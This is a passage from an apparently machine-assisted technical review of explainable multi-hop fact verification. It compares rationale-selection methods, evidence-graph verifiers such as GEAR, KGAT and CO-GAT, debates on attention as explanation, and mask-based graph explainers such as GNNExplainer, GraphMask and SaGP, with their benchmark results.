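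On FEVER, a version that could choose one or two sentences labelled 90.6% of claims correctly, compared with 90.2% for an ordinary BERT that read the whole document. Its rationales had a sentence-level F1 of 83.8 against the human marks, although it had trained without them. The table compares it with the earlier models on ERASER's version of FEVER, using word-level F1, which is lower than the sentence-level score.

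| Model | Human marks in training | Verdict F1 | Rationale F1, by word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design, rebuilt by DeYoung and colleagues | None | 71.8 | 0.0 |
| Same, with marks | All | 71.9 | 23.4 |
| Pipeline, DeYoung and colleagues | All | 87.7 | 81.2 |
| Paranjape and colleagues | None | 84.7 | 42.7 |
| Same, with some marks | 25% | 88.8 | 63.9 |
| Glockner and colleagues, up to two sentences | None | 90.6 | 77.5 |
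| Same, with marks | All | 91.1 | 84.6 |

These results provide little information about combining evidence. Almost all the claims in this version of FEVER can be verified with one sentence, and the two-sentence model selected a pair in at most 1.3% of cases.

MultiRC is a better test because its annotators marked at least two sentences as necessary for every question. In this reading-comprehension dataset, a model decides whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. A model restricted to one sentence was still right 66.8% of the time, compared with 67.7% for ordinary BERT. The restricted model must therefore often have been right using only part of the necessary evidence.

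Glockner and colleagues traced much of this success to word overlap. The model tended to accept an answer when some sentence repeated the answer's words and to reject it when none did. Ordinary BERT seems to use similar cues. Its F1 was 93.3 on the 2,314 items that all three single-sentence models answered correctly, but 11.8 on the 641 that all three got wrong. The single-sentence models are therefore useful for identifying questions that a verifier can answer without combining sentences.

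Training on human marks can improve a rationale's appearance more than its faithfulness. After this training, the two-sentence model chose pairs for about half of the MultiRC items. Glockner and colleagues examined pairs that combined the sentence chosen by the unsupervised model with one new sentence. When the model accepted the answer, the original sentence alone produced the same verdict 96.8% of the time, compared with only 51.3% for the new sentence alone. The model may have added the new sentence mainly to match the annotators' marks.

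The approach also depends on each document containing evidence for only one side, as FEVER documents do. On film reviews, which mix praise and criticism, its accuracy was 60.6%, compared with 90.1% for BERT. Fact-checking with conflicting sources would be closer to the film-review case.

### Why larger combinations are impractical

Extending this method to multi-hop claims would require the network to judge sets of evidence pieces as well as single ones. Twenty pieces form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples, 4,845 sets of four and 15,504 sets of five. If order matters, as it does when "she" refers back to an earlier sentence, there are almost 1.9 million sequences of five. Training compares all the candidates for a claim at once, so they must all fit in memory.

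Processing even two sentences together took too much computation for Glockner and colleagues, so they processed each sentence separately and represented a pair by taking the larger of the two sentences' values at each position. Because neither sentence affects how the other is processed, the network can't use one to identify who "she" is in the other. They give this as one reason the model rarely chose pairs.

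They suggest a greedy search that keeps the best single sentences and extends only those. This would have trouble with the town-hall claim in the earlier example. The sentence naming the architect raises confidence by only 0.05 on its own, so the search might drop it before trying it with the sentence about the architect's birthplace.

### Reading the sentences together

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, chose the opposite trade-off. Their model processes the claim and the whole document together, scores each sentence as part of the rationale, and uses the scores in computing the verdict. It trains on human marks and on up to three further objectives:

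- *Faithfulness* rewards the model when the selected sentences alone preserve the verdict and the remaining sentences alone do not. It also penalises selecting too many or too few sentences.
- *Data consistency* hides random words in the input and penalises changes in the sentence scores.
- *Confidence indication* penalises the model when its confidence in the verdict is hard to predict from the sentence scores.

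On FEVER the objectives made only small differences to accuracy and to agreement with human marks:

| Training | Verdict accuracy (%) | Rationale F1, by sentence | Verdict and full rationale both correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human marks only | 89.4 | 93.9 | 80.1 |
| With data consistency | 89.7 | 94.4 | 80.8 |
| With faithfulness | 89.6 | 93.3 | 75.4 |
| With confidence indication | 87.9 | 93.8 | 78.5 |
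| With all three | 89.6 | 94.3 | 80.9 |

The faithfulness objective had a larger effect on how faithful the rationales were. The selected sentences alone preserved the verdict for 97.4% of claims, up from 85.1%, so the rationales became more sufficient. They became only slightly more necessary, since the remaining sentences alone still preserved the verdict for 83.6% of claims, down from 85.1%.

Some FEVER documents contain several valid rationales, which explains part of this. The wording of the claims probably explains more. With no document, the model trained on human marks still labelled 75.7% of claims correctly. The faithfulness objective reduced this to 73.9%, so the model's dependence on wording barely changed.

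Since every sentence affects the representation of every other, nothing guarantees that the sentences this model leaves out of its rationale had no effect on its verdict. Training encourages the model to rely on the sentences it selects, but experimenters have to test whether it does. Reading the sentences together also made it harder to learn rationales without human annotations. F1 on FEVER fell to 56.1, and the three objectives raised it only to 57.3.

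Joint reading helped when the evidence was spread over several sentences. On MultiRC, the version trained on human annotations alone had a rationale F1 of 78.3, compared with 51.4 for the best model from Glockner and colleagues. Excluding the rest of the document makes a rationale easier to trust but removes the context that multi-hop evidence depends on.

### Hiding the verdict in the selection

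A selector that reads all the evidence can work out the verdict itself and pass it to the predictor through its choice of sentence. Suppose it keeps the first sentence whenever the evidence supports the claim and the last sentence whenever the evidence refutes it. If the predictor can tell the two apart, for instance because first sentences usually introduce a person, it can learn this code and give accurate verdicts. Exclusion would hold completely, since the predictor used only the displayed sentence. But that sentence would signal the verdict without justifying it, so readers would misunderstand how the model used it.

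Such a code needs very little capacity. Choosing one piece out of 20 can convey more than four bits, and distinguishing "supported" from "refuted" takes only one. Codes are even easier to form when the model selects individual words. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) notes that a model free to choose single words can pick uninformative ones such as "a" or "the".

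It is hard to tell how often this happens. In DeYoung's experiments, the rebuilt model of Lei and colleagues scored 71.8 on FEVER verdicts although its rationales had no overlap with the human marks. That could indicate a code, but Atanasova's results suggest that the claims alone could explain such a score.

Training the selector separately from the predictor removes any reward for encoding the verdict in the choice of sentences. The selector in DeYoung's pipeline never trains on verdicts, and the one in FRESH isn't rewarded when the predictor succeeds. FRESH could still reveal the verdict by accident, because its importance scores come from a model that has already learned to predict it. The design of Glockner and colleagues is more restrictive because the score of an irrelevant sentence can't depend on what another sentence contains. The network therefore can't use an irrelevant sentence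 to signal an answer it found in another, though it can still use the wording of the claim.

A practical check is to give the rationales to a reader who doesn't know any code. In Jain's study, people who saw only the passages FRESH selected from MultiRC judged 69% of answers correctly, compared with 65% for random passages of the same length and 87% for human-marked rationales. The text a predictor actually relies on can therefore be poor evidence for a person, though this result doesn't show that FRESH used a code.

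### Getting stuck on poor evidence

Joint training has another problem, which Yu and colleagues call *interlocking*. Suppose sentence 1 is better evidence than sentence 2, but the selector happens to start by choosing sentence 2. The predictor then learns to use sentence 2 and has no practice with sentence 1. If the selector tries sentence 1, the predictor does badly, so training pushes the selector back. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with losses for each combination, where lower is better:

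| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector chooses sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector chooses sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best combination of selector and predictor has a loss of 1. To reach it from the combination with a loss of 2, both must change together, because changing only the selector raises the loss to 10 and changing only the predictor raises it to 20.

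Changing the selector gradually doesn't help either. Suppose it chooses sentence 1 with probability *p*. A predictor fitted to sentence 1 has an expected loss of 20 − 19*p*, and one fitted to sentence 2 has an expected loss of 2 + 8*p*. Even if the better predictor is always available, the loss rises from 2 at *p* = 0 to about 7.3 at *p* = 2/3 before falling to 1 at *p* = 1. Yu and colleagues prove that, in general, the loss with the best predictor for each selection policy is a concave function of the selector's probabilities. Training that moves downhill can therefore end at the wrong extreme, such as *p* = 0 in this example.

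Their remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor during training that receives all the text, weighted by the selector's probabilities, so it keeps learning from sentences the selector rarely chooses. Training also penalises disagreement between the two predictors. Only the original predictor is kept after training, which restores the guarantee that the predictor can't use unselected sentences. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) argues that A2R isn't guaranteed to escape interlocking and has an extra setting to tune.

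Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, also say that earlier remedies in general only reduce the problem. They train the selector and predictor separately and look for good selectors with a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly varies a population of candidates and keeps the best. This search can jump between distant solutions without passing through the worse ones in between. Their model outperformed several competitors on one synthetic and one real-world benchmark.

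Glockner and colleagues' network has no separate selector to lock in, and it scores every sentence throughout training. Still, in one of three training runs on MultiRC, it never selected a correct rationale, though it answered 61.3% of items correctly. Glockner and colleagues suspect that an unlucky start made the network settle on arbitrary features too soon. Multi-hop claims may make such failures more likely, because a sentence that is useful only in combination with another provides little training signal until the model has found the other sentence too.

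## How do graph models represent relations between pieces of evidence?

From 2019 onwards, many researchers tried *evidence graphs*, a compromise between judging each sentence alone and reading all the evidence as one text. The verifier first processes each piece of evidence separately, then passes information between pieces along explicit links.

The pieces are the graph's *nodes* and the links are its *edges*. A typical graph verifier works like this:

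1. A language model such as BERT reads the claim together with one piece of evidence and produces a list of numbers, the node's *representation*. It does the same for every other piece.
2. A rule determines which nodes to connect.
3. In *message passing*, the network recalculates each node's representation from those of its neighbours. After two rounds, a node can contain information from its neighbours' neighbours.
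4. A *readout* combines all the nodes into one representation, and a classifier converts that into a verdict.

In the Sardouk example, message passing could bring the athlete's name from the first sentence to the node for the sentence that calls her "she".

### Why plain averaging loses the evidence

The simplest widely used form of message passing is the *graph convolution*, which Thomas Kipf and Max Welling introduced in 2017. The new representation of node *i* is

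*hᵢ*′ = ReLU( Σⱼ *W hⱼ* / √(*dᵢdⱼ*) )

The sum covers the neighbours of node *i* and usually node *i* itself, through an edge called a *self-loop*. *W* is a matrix learned in training, *d* is the number of connections a node has, including the self-loop, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose *W* is 1 and three nodes are each represented by one number: 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.0 for C, a distractor. In a *complete graph*, which connects every node to every other, each node here has three connections, counting one to itself, so every weight in the sum is 1/3. The new value of A is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.0)/3 = 0.5, and B and C get the same value because they average the same three numbers. After one round, the readout can't distinguish the useful evidence from the distractor. Longer representations don't help, since the network averages each position in the same way.

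*Graph attention* replaces the fixed weights with weights that depend on the content of both nodes:

*αᵢⱼ* = exp(*eᵢⱼ*) / Σₖ exp(*eᵢₖ*)

*hᵢ*′ = Σⱼ *αᵢⱼ hⱼ*

A small trained network calculates the score *eᵢⱼ* from the representations of nodes *i* and *j*. Some versions also apply *W* and ReLU. With these invented weights, the three nodes stay different:

| Receiving node | Weight on A (0.9) | Weight on B (0.6) | Weight on C (0.0) | New value |
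|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.30 |

The weights have to differ between receiving nodes, because if all three nodes used the weights in the first row, they would all end up at 0.72. Even with different weights, attention only slows the blending. The gap between the highest and lowest values falls from 0.9 to 0.42 in one round, and to about 0.20 if a second round reuses these weights.

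A mask can block messages from C to the useful nodes, A and B. With equal weights, A and B then both become 0.75, while C becomes 0.5 because it still averages all three values. Another remedy is to store each node's new value alongside its old one, which gives (0.5, 0.9), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.0) in the original example.

### Graph verifiers from 2019 to 2024

*GEAR* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2019) is an early graph-based verifier. It connects up to five retrieved sentences in a complete graph with self-loops and passes messages between them by attention. The readout can average the nodes, take the largest value at each position, or weight the nodes by attention based on the claim.

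GEAR's *FEVER score* was 67.10%. This is the share of claims that get the right verdict and, unless the label is "not enough information", a complete set of retrieved evidence. BERT scored 65.64% when it read the same sentences as one continuous text. That baseline could read at most 240 tokens (words or parts of words) of evidence, so missing text may explain some of the difference.

Zhou and colleagues also tested message passing on a harder subset of 7,870 claims. Accuracy rose from 66.17% with no message passing to 67.44% with two rounds, then fell to 66.53% with three. They concluded that checking these claims requires passing information between pieces of evidence over several rounds. But the subset contains all 6,666 development claims labelled "not enough information", which leaves about 1,200 that need several pieces of evidence for a "supported" or "refuted" verdict. The improvement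 could have come mostly from the model getting better at recognizing when evidence is missing.

KGAT, from Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-grained Fact Verification with Kernel Graph Attention Network*, also uses a complete graph but chooses messages word by word. For each word *i* in the sending piece, it measures the similarity *Mᵢⱼ* to every word *j* in the receiving piece. It then summarises these similarities with 21 *kernels*, each centred on a different level of similarity μₖ:

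*Kₖ* = log Σⱼ exp( −(*Mᵢⱼ* − μₖ)² / 2δₖ² )

Each kernel gives a soft count of the words whose similarity is near μₖ, and δₖ sets how near. The model uses these counts to calculate how much of word *i* to include in the message. One test claim is that Al Jardine is an American rhythm guitarist. One sentence describes Jardine as an American musician, and another describes "he" as the band's rhythm guitarist. In the message from the second sentence to the first, KGAT put most weight on "rhythm guitarist" and on Jardine's name, which came from the page title.

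KGAT also stores each node's original representation next to the incoming messages, so its nodes can't become identical through averaging. Each node then produces its own verdict. A second set of kernels compares each piece with the claim to give the node a *selection probability*, and the final verdict is a weighted sum:

*P*(verdict) = Σₚ *P*(verdict | node *p*) × *P*(node *p*)

If three nodes give "supported" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and their selection probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the combined "supported" probability is 0.63 + 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.78.

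KGAT's best FEVER score was 70.38%, but only part of its lead over GEAR came from the graph. With GEAR's retrieval method and BERT size, KGAT scored 68.16%, about one point higher than GEAR. A better retriever and a larger language model added the other 2.2 points.

On the 1,960 development claims that need several pieces of evidence, KGAT scored 39.23%, compared with 38.21% for ordinary graph attention, a difference of about 20 claims. When Liu and colleagues supplied the correct evidence, the score on these claims rose to 85.15%, higher than the 82.62% on claims that need one piece. Most of the difficulty on FEVER's multi-hop claims therefore seems to come from finding the evidence.

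Other models changed where pieces of evidence interact. In Transformer-XH, which Chen Zhao and colleagues published in 2020, each text has a summary token that receives information from the summary tokens of linked texts inside the language model, between its ordinary processing steps. The words of one text can then be interpreted in light of another before the model finishes processing either. In 2021, Jiasheng Si and colleagues changed the final step. Their model, TARSA, checks whether the claim and the evidence share a topic, then uses a *capsule network* to group pieces of evidence by their stance towards the claim. It scored 70.70% on FEVER.

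Lan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Evidence based Fact Verification via A Confidential Graph Neural Network*, tackled the spread of irrelevant information through a complete graph. Before any messages pass, their model, CO-GAT, blends each node with a blank node that contains the claim and no evidence:

new node = *s* × original node + (1 − *s*) × blank node

The confidence *s* is the model's estimated probability that the piece belongs to the human-marked evidence. A distractor with an *s* of 0.1 would look mostly like a claim with nothing to support or refute it.

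CO-GAT scored 73.59%, compared with 72.56% for the same network without the mask. Restricting *s* to 0 or 1 lowered the score to 72.70%. Lan and colleagues attribute the drop to mistakes that erase useful evidence completely. The soft mask avoids this, but it never fully excludes a distractor.

### What counts as a connection

GEAR, KGAT and CO-GAT link every pair of pieces of evidence and rely on training to find the useful links. With 20 pieces, most of the 190 links would involve a distractor. Other designs use rules to restrict the links in advance, and the Sardouk claim illustrates which links each rule would include or miss.

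| Edges connect | Example | Effect on the Sardouk evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | GEAR, KGAT, CO-GAT | Includes all the needed links, along with links to every distractor |
| Mentions of the same name | Entity graphs for question answering | Links the sentences that mention Seoul, but probably not "she" to Sardouk |
| Pieces from the same document | IMCI, which also has a graph for links between documents | Links "she" to Sardouk's name, but also to the sentence about Nancy Khalaf |
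| Entities with a recorded relation | FACTKG | Works only if a database contains the relation, which is unlikely for a place in a heat |

Edges can also have a type, such as "same document" or "built by". The survey *Graph Neural Networks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that basic graph networks need to be extended to use edge or node types.

Relations in a *knowledge graph*, a database of facts about entities, are the most precise kind of edge. *FACTKG* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) provides a dataset of 108,674 claims to check against DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. One claim is that a company in Papenburg built the ship AIDAstella. The claim is supported if DBpedia records a company as the ship's builder and records the same company as located in Papenburg. The path from ship to company to town is then the reason for the verdict. This works only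 for claims that the database covers.

Kim and colleagues adapted GEAR to retrieve such paths and judge the claims. Its accuracy was 77.65%, compared with 65.20% for BERT given only the claim. On multi-hop claims, though, it scored 68.84%, slightly below BERT's 70.06%. Kim and colleagues suggest that longer chains made the model more likely to retrieve the wrong path. Their verifier converted each path to text and processed the paths with a Transformer encoder, the kind of network BERT is built from, rather than passing messages along the database's relations.

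### Graphs that grow with the evidence

Two verifiers from 2025 build a sequence of graphs instead of one. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Paths as Signals*, argue that a single graph of all the evidence loses the order in which a chain of reasoning develops. Their model, SR-MFV, retrieves one piece of evidence at a time, using the claim and the earlier pieces to search for the next. The first graph contains the claim and the first piece, the second graph adds the second piece, and so on.

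The model's nodes are words instead of whole sentences. Edges join neighbouring words and different mentions of the same thing, so this design could link "she" directly to "Sardouk". The model also learns edges, adding one between two words when their representations score above a threshold. It then uses attention to combine the graphs, so an early stage of the chain can get more weight than a late one.

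SR-MFV's accuracy on HoVer was 79.05% for two-hop claims, 77.93% for three-hop claims and 78.36% for four-hop claims. CO-GAT's was 77.85%, 76.40% and 75.11%, so SR-MFV's lead was largest for four-hop claims. Growing the graph explains only part of this lead, since accuracy fell by just 0.48, 0.68 and 0.68 points when Zheng and colleagues replaced the sequence with a single graph. The retrieval order only approximates the order of reasoning, because a search can find the last piece of evidence in a reasoning chain first.

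*MRR-FV* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, also 2025) builds one graph per retrieval step, with whole sentences as nodes. It learns edges between similar nodes and reduces the attention between nodes that are far apart in the graph. It also shortens the search query at each step so that accumulated evidence doesn't pull the search away from the claim. Its FEVER score was 78.25%, compared with 77.37% without the graph and 77.02% with all the evidence retrieved in one step. On HoVer, its F1 averaged over the labels was 71.66 for two hops and 62.72 for four. These F1 scores can't be compared with SR-MFV's figures, which are accuracies.

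*MEVER* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) extends graphs to images such as charts, linking them to texts and connecting all the retrieved pieces to one another. On the paper's own dataset of claims about charts in AI papers, with the correct evidence supplied, the model's F1 was 71.6, compared with 68.7 for KGAT. Without images, it fell to 66.3, so the improvement over KGAT came from the charts and not from a better way of connecting text. *HyperReCo* (2026), which addresses question answering, uses edges that can join more than two pieces and converts the learned connections into explicit paths to guide a language model.

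### Is the graph necessary?

If every node is connected to every other, graph attention becomes very similar to *self-attention*, the mechanism a language model uses to relate each word to all the others. *Is Graph Structure Necessary for Multi-hop Question Answering?* (Shao, Cui and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a graph adds anything to a model that already has self-attention. It used HotpotQA, where each question comes with two relevant paragraphs and eight distractors.

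Researchers rebuilt an existing graph model on top of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. RoBERTa took the question and up to three selected paragraphs together as input. The graph connected names that matched exactly or occurred in the same sentence. The researchers then removed the graph, both when training could adjust RoBERTa and when RoBERTa stayed fixed. They scored the models by joint F1, which covers both the answer and the supporting sentences.

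| | With graph | Without graph |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa adjusted in training | 73.93 | 73.78 |
| RoBERTa fixed | 63.75 | 59.76 |

The graph made a clear difference only when RoBERTa couldn't adapt to the task. Even then, replacing the graph with two ordinary Transformer layers gave a slightly higher score, 63.82. In a separate comparison, attention restricted to the graph's edges scored 61.91 and unrestricted attention between the same names scored 61.77, so the choice of edges hardly mattered. The graphs contained 28.8% of all possible edges on average, and sparser graphs might have made more difference.

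Shao and colleagues also found that RoBERTa had attention patterns the graph could not represent. In one example, "Sri Lanka" in the second sentence attended strongly to the name "Julian Bolling" in the first. They infer that RoBERTa had linked "he" in the second sentence to Bolling, a connection that a rule based on matching names would miss.

This result doesn't carry over directly to GEAR or KGAT. Shao's language model read the paragraphs together, so it could combine their information before the graph was applied. GEAR and KGAT process each piece of evidence separately, and without message passing they would combine the pieces only at the readout. A fairer comparison for these verifiers is with a language model that reads all the evidence as one text.

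Lan and colleagues made that comparison with two other language models. With T5, reading the evidence as one text scored 72.43% on FEVER, ordinary graph attention 72.05% and CO-GAT 72.60%. With GPT-2, the scores were 68.09%, 67.73% and 68.35%. With both models, ordinary graph attention scored slightly lower than using no graph, and CO-GAT, with its masking, scored only slightly higher, so the advantage that GEAR had over plain BERT in 2019 had disappeared.

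The strongest evidence for graphs is that MRR-FV scores 0.88 points lower without one. The HoVer results that Zheng and colleagues report for SR-MFV are weaker evidence. In those results, GEAR beats DeBERTa, a language model without a graph, by 0.56 points on two-hop claims and 1.45 on four-hop claims. This fits the idea that graphs help more with longer chains, though the two systems may differ in other ways.

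ProoFVer, a 2022 system, verifies claims without an evidence graph by generating a logical proof as text. It scored 76.82% on FEVER, higher than the graph-based CO-GAT scored two years later.

| Model | Year | How it combines evidence | FEVER score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT baseline (Zhou and colleagues) | 2019 | One continuous text | 65.64 |
| GEAR | 2019 | Complete graph | 67.10 |
| KGAT | 2019 | Complete graph, messages chosen by word | 70.38 |
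| TARSA | 2021 | Evidence grouped by stance | 70.70 |
| ProoFVer | 2022 | Generated proof | 76.82 |
| CO-GAT | 2024 | Complete graph with a mask | 73.59 |
| SR-MFV | 2025 | Sequence of growing graphs | 77.62 |
| MRR-FV | 2025 | One graph per retrieval step | 78.25 |

The 11-point rise since GEAR also reflects better retrieval and larger language models. In comparisons that isolate the graph, it usually adds about one point or less. Graph networks have also served as a point of comparison for language models. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), for instance, includes one as a baseline alongside the reasoning model Qwen3-14B.

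### Does a high weight explain the verdict?

Even if a graph adds little accuracy, it might make a verifier easier to understand, because it assigns a number to every piece of evidence and every link. Researchers have disputed whether such numbers count as explanations since 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace reported that attention weights in text classifiers often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as the effect of leaving it out. They also found that very different weights could give almost the same output.

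Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one input at a time while leaving the rest of the model alone. Changing weights this way doesn't show that training could produce a model with those weights. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only one possible. The four researchers later developed FRESH, which avoids the dispute by giving the predictor only the extracted text.

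There is a good case for treating KGAT's weights as explanations, because its selection probabilities are part of the formula for the verdict. A node with a selection probability of 0.05 can therefore contribute at most 0.05 to the final probability. KGAT's top-ranked sentence also covered nearly 80% of the human-marked evidence, although this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

After message passing, however, a node no longer stands for one piece of evidence, but for a mixture. If the readout gives nodes A, B and C weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 after the round of attention in the earlier table, the original A's share of the result is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50. B's share is 0.35 and C's is 0.15, so a reader who relied on the readout weights would overrate A and underrate B. In KGAT, too, a sentence with a low selection probability can affect the verdict through its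 messages to a sentence with a high one. This multiplication can't recover the first sentence's share, because each node turns its mixture into a verdict before the final sum.

Lan and colleagues found signs of this mixing in CO-GAT. When they scaled down the confidence scores to remove evidence from the nodes, the readout weights stayed nearly uniform. They concluded that CO-GAT selects evidence mainly through its edge weights rather than its readout weights. The edge weights can also mislead. For a claim about *CHiPs*, the name of both a television series and a film, CO-GAT put more edge weight on a sentence with an irrelevant date than the unmasked model did. But the sentence's confidence was only 0.28, so most of what its node passed on came from the blank node.

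A model can also perform well when its weights are uninformative. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary graph attention spread its readout weights almost evenly over the sentences, yet its FEVER score was only 0.6 points below KGAT's under the same conditions. Even if the weights ranked the evidence clearly, every piece would still be connected to the verdict, because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero.

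## How can the rationale be extracted as part of an evidence graph?

A method can search the evidence graph for a *subgraph* (a selection of its nodes and edges) that is enough to produce the verdict, instead of weighting every piece of evidence. The selected nodes are the rationale. Si and colleagues (2022) took this approach to multi-hop claims with SaGP (salience-aware graph perturbation). SaGP adapts a general technique that explains a graph network by fitting a mask to it after training.

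### Fitting a mask to a trained network

The technique comes from Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*. They leave the trained network's parameters alone and look for the subgraph *G*ₛ that shares the most information with the network's output *Y*:

*I*(*Y*, *G*ₛ) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *G*ₛ)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *H*(*Y*) can't change because the network is fixed, so the best subgraph is the one that makes the network's prediction least uncertain. Trying every subgraph is impossible. Twenty pieces of evidence have 380 edges between them, counting each direction separately, which gives more than 10¹¹⁴ possible subgraphs.

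GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge a mask value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the messages along that edge by it. It then adjusts all the values together to minimise

−log *P*(*y* | *A* ⊙ σ(*M*)) + size penalty + entropy penalty

Here *y* is the output to be explained, *A* is a table with a 1 for every edge, and *M* holds the scores that the method learns. The sigmoid function σ converts the scores into mask values, and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The size penalty is the sum of the mask values. The entropy penalty is 0.69 for a value of 0.5 but only 0.06 for 0.99, so it pushes values towards 0 or 1. Finally, the method discards edges with low mask values.

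Adjusting all the mask values together suits multi-hop evidence, because the mask can keep two edges that are useful only in combination. But the resulting subgraph may not show any sentences being combined. A verifier's readout draws on every node, so the subgraph doesn't have to be connected, as Ying and colleagues point out for networks that classify whole graphs. It could include two sentences with no edge between them.

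### Masks that fit one example too well

A mask can reproduce a network's output without showing how the network reached it. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, showed this with a counting task. Each graph had 6 to 12 coloured edges meeting at one central node, and a network had to decide whether one colour was more common than another. The network learned to do this perfectly, so it must have counted every edge of both colours. The masks from GNNExplainer recovered only 16.8% of those edges. When the answer was yes, a single edge of the more common colour was enough to reproduce it, so the penalty on mask size removed the others.

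Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this *hindsight bias*. In the Sardouk example, if the sentence that mentions Lebanon, Seoul and 1988 were enough on its own for a "supported" verdict, a mask might keep only that sentence, even if the verifier had also used the table.

GraphMask trains a small network on many examples to predict which edges are unnecessary. For each edge, this network receives only the information available when a message passes along it, so it can't base its prediction on the model's final output. GraphMask found all the necessary edges in the counting task, with a precision of 98.8%.

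They also applied GraphMask to a three-layer graph network for multi-hop question answering. It kept 27% of the edges, and accuracy fell by only 0.4%. When they instead fitted masks to one question at a time, 91.0% of the kept edges were in the top layer and 0.4% in the bottom one. But removing the bottom layer lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer, so most of the edges these masks kept were in the wrong layer.

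The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) also warns that masks optimised separately for each graph may lack a global view, but SaGP still fits its masks this way.

### How SaGP works

SaGP starts with a trained verifier and adds a mask and a selector:

1. RoBERTa reads the claim with each piece of evidence and the title of the piece's Wikipedia page. A table cell first becomes a sentence, such as "In May Sardouk, the header is Rank, the value is 6." Kotonya, Spooner and colleagues, in *Graph Reasoning with Context-Aware Linearization for Interpretable Fact Extraction and Verification*, had used a similar conversion in an earlier graph verifier for FEVEROUS.
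2. The pieces form a complete graph, and two layers of graph convolution pass messages between them. Si and colleagues freeze the weights of these layers.
3. A mask reduces the messages along some edges, or from some nodes.
4. A selector gives each node a probability of belonging to the rationale.
5. A final layer gives the verdict from the sum of the nodes, weighted by those probabilities.

The *edge mask* adds one factor to the graph convolution:

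*hᵢ*′ = ReLU( Σⱼ σ(*pⱼᵢ*) *W hⱼ* / √(*dᵢdⱼ*) )

The score *pⱼᵢ* controls the message from node *j* to node *i*, and a separate score, *pᵢⱼ*, controls the message in the other direction. The scores are separate because one piece of text may help to interpret another without needing help itself. For example, the sentence with Sardouk's full name helps to interpret the one that calls her "she".

The *node mask* has one score for each sending node, whichever node receives the message:

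*hᵢ*′ = ReLU( Σⱼ σ(*mⱼ*) *W hⱼ* / √(*dᵢdⱼ*) )

After the masked message passing, each node has a representation *uᵢ*. The selector converts it into two probabilities that add up to 1: *sᵢ* for belonging to the rationale and 1 − *sᵢ* for belonging to the rest. The representation of the whole subgraph is

*R* = Σᵢ *sᵢuᵢ*

The fitting uses five losses. In the table, *S* contains both probabilities for every node, *U* contains the representations *uᵢ*, and *I* is the identity matrix. The paper describes the size and entropy losses only in words, so the table gives their usual forms, where *v* is a mask value.

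| Loss | Formula | Purpose | Weight with edge mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | cross-entropy between the subgraph's verdict and the full graph's | Keep the original verdict | 1 |
| Compactness | ‖norm(*SᵀAS*) − *I*‖ | Separate the rationale from the rest | 1 |
| Topology | cross-entropy between σ(*UUᵀ*) and *A* | Preserve the original graph's structure | 1 |
| Size | Σ *v* | Close unnecessary edges | 0.005 |
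| Entropy | −*v* log *v* − (1 − *v*) log(1 − *v*) | Move mask values towards 0 or 1 | 0.1 |

For the node mask, the weights of the last two losses rise to 0.1 and 1. None of the losses uses the correct verdict or any human marks, although the frozen verifier learned from correct verdicts. Si and colleagues fit the masks to each claim for 100 epochs.

### Results on FEVEROUS

The test set contained 7,389 supported or refuted claims. Each came with 20 pieces of evidence, of which annotators had marked an average of 4.26 as the rationale (1.43 sentences and 2.83 table cells). Si and colleagues compared SaGP with several earlier methods, first without the human-marked rationales and then with them. For the second comparison, they replaced the compactness loss with one that trained the selector on those rationales.

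| Method | Verdict accuracy (%) | Rationale F1 | Exact match (%) | Verdict and full rationale both correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without marks** | | | | |
| Glockner and colleagues, two sentences | 52.93 | 18.75 | 16.83 | 1.13 |
| Information bottleneck, Paranjape and colleagues | 77.30 | 65.28 | 20.08 | 15.76 |
| SaGP, edge mask | 85.15 | 80.08 | 45.33 | 41.17 |
| SaGP, node mask | 82.26 | 70.47 | 38.56 | 33.61 |
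| SaGP, both masks | 82.08 | 70.40 | 38.66 | 33.90 |
| **With marks** | | | | |
| Pipeline, DeYoung and colleagues | 69.80 | 77.56 | 44.83 | 31.23 |
| Transformer-XH, selecting by attention | 74.33 | 76.70 | 49.10 | 40.22 |
| Information bottleneck | 79.17 | 65.68 | 20.08 | 16.37 |
| SaGP, edge mask | 85.25 | 80.49 | 48.22 | 43.36 |
| SaGP, node mask | 81.54 | 84.50 | 56.23 | 47.67 |
| SaGP, both masks | 82.15 | 85.80 | 61.94 | 53.19 |

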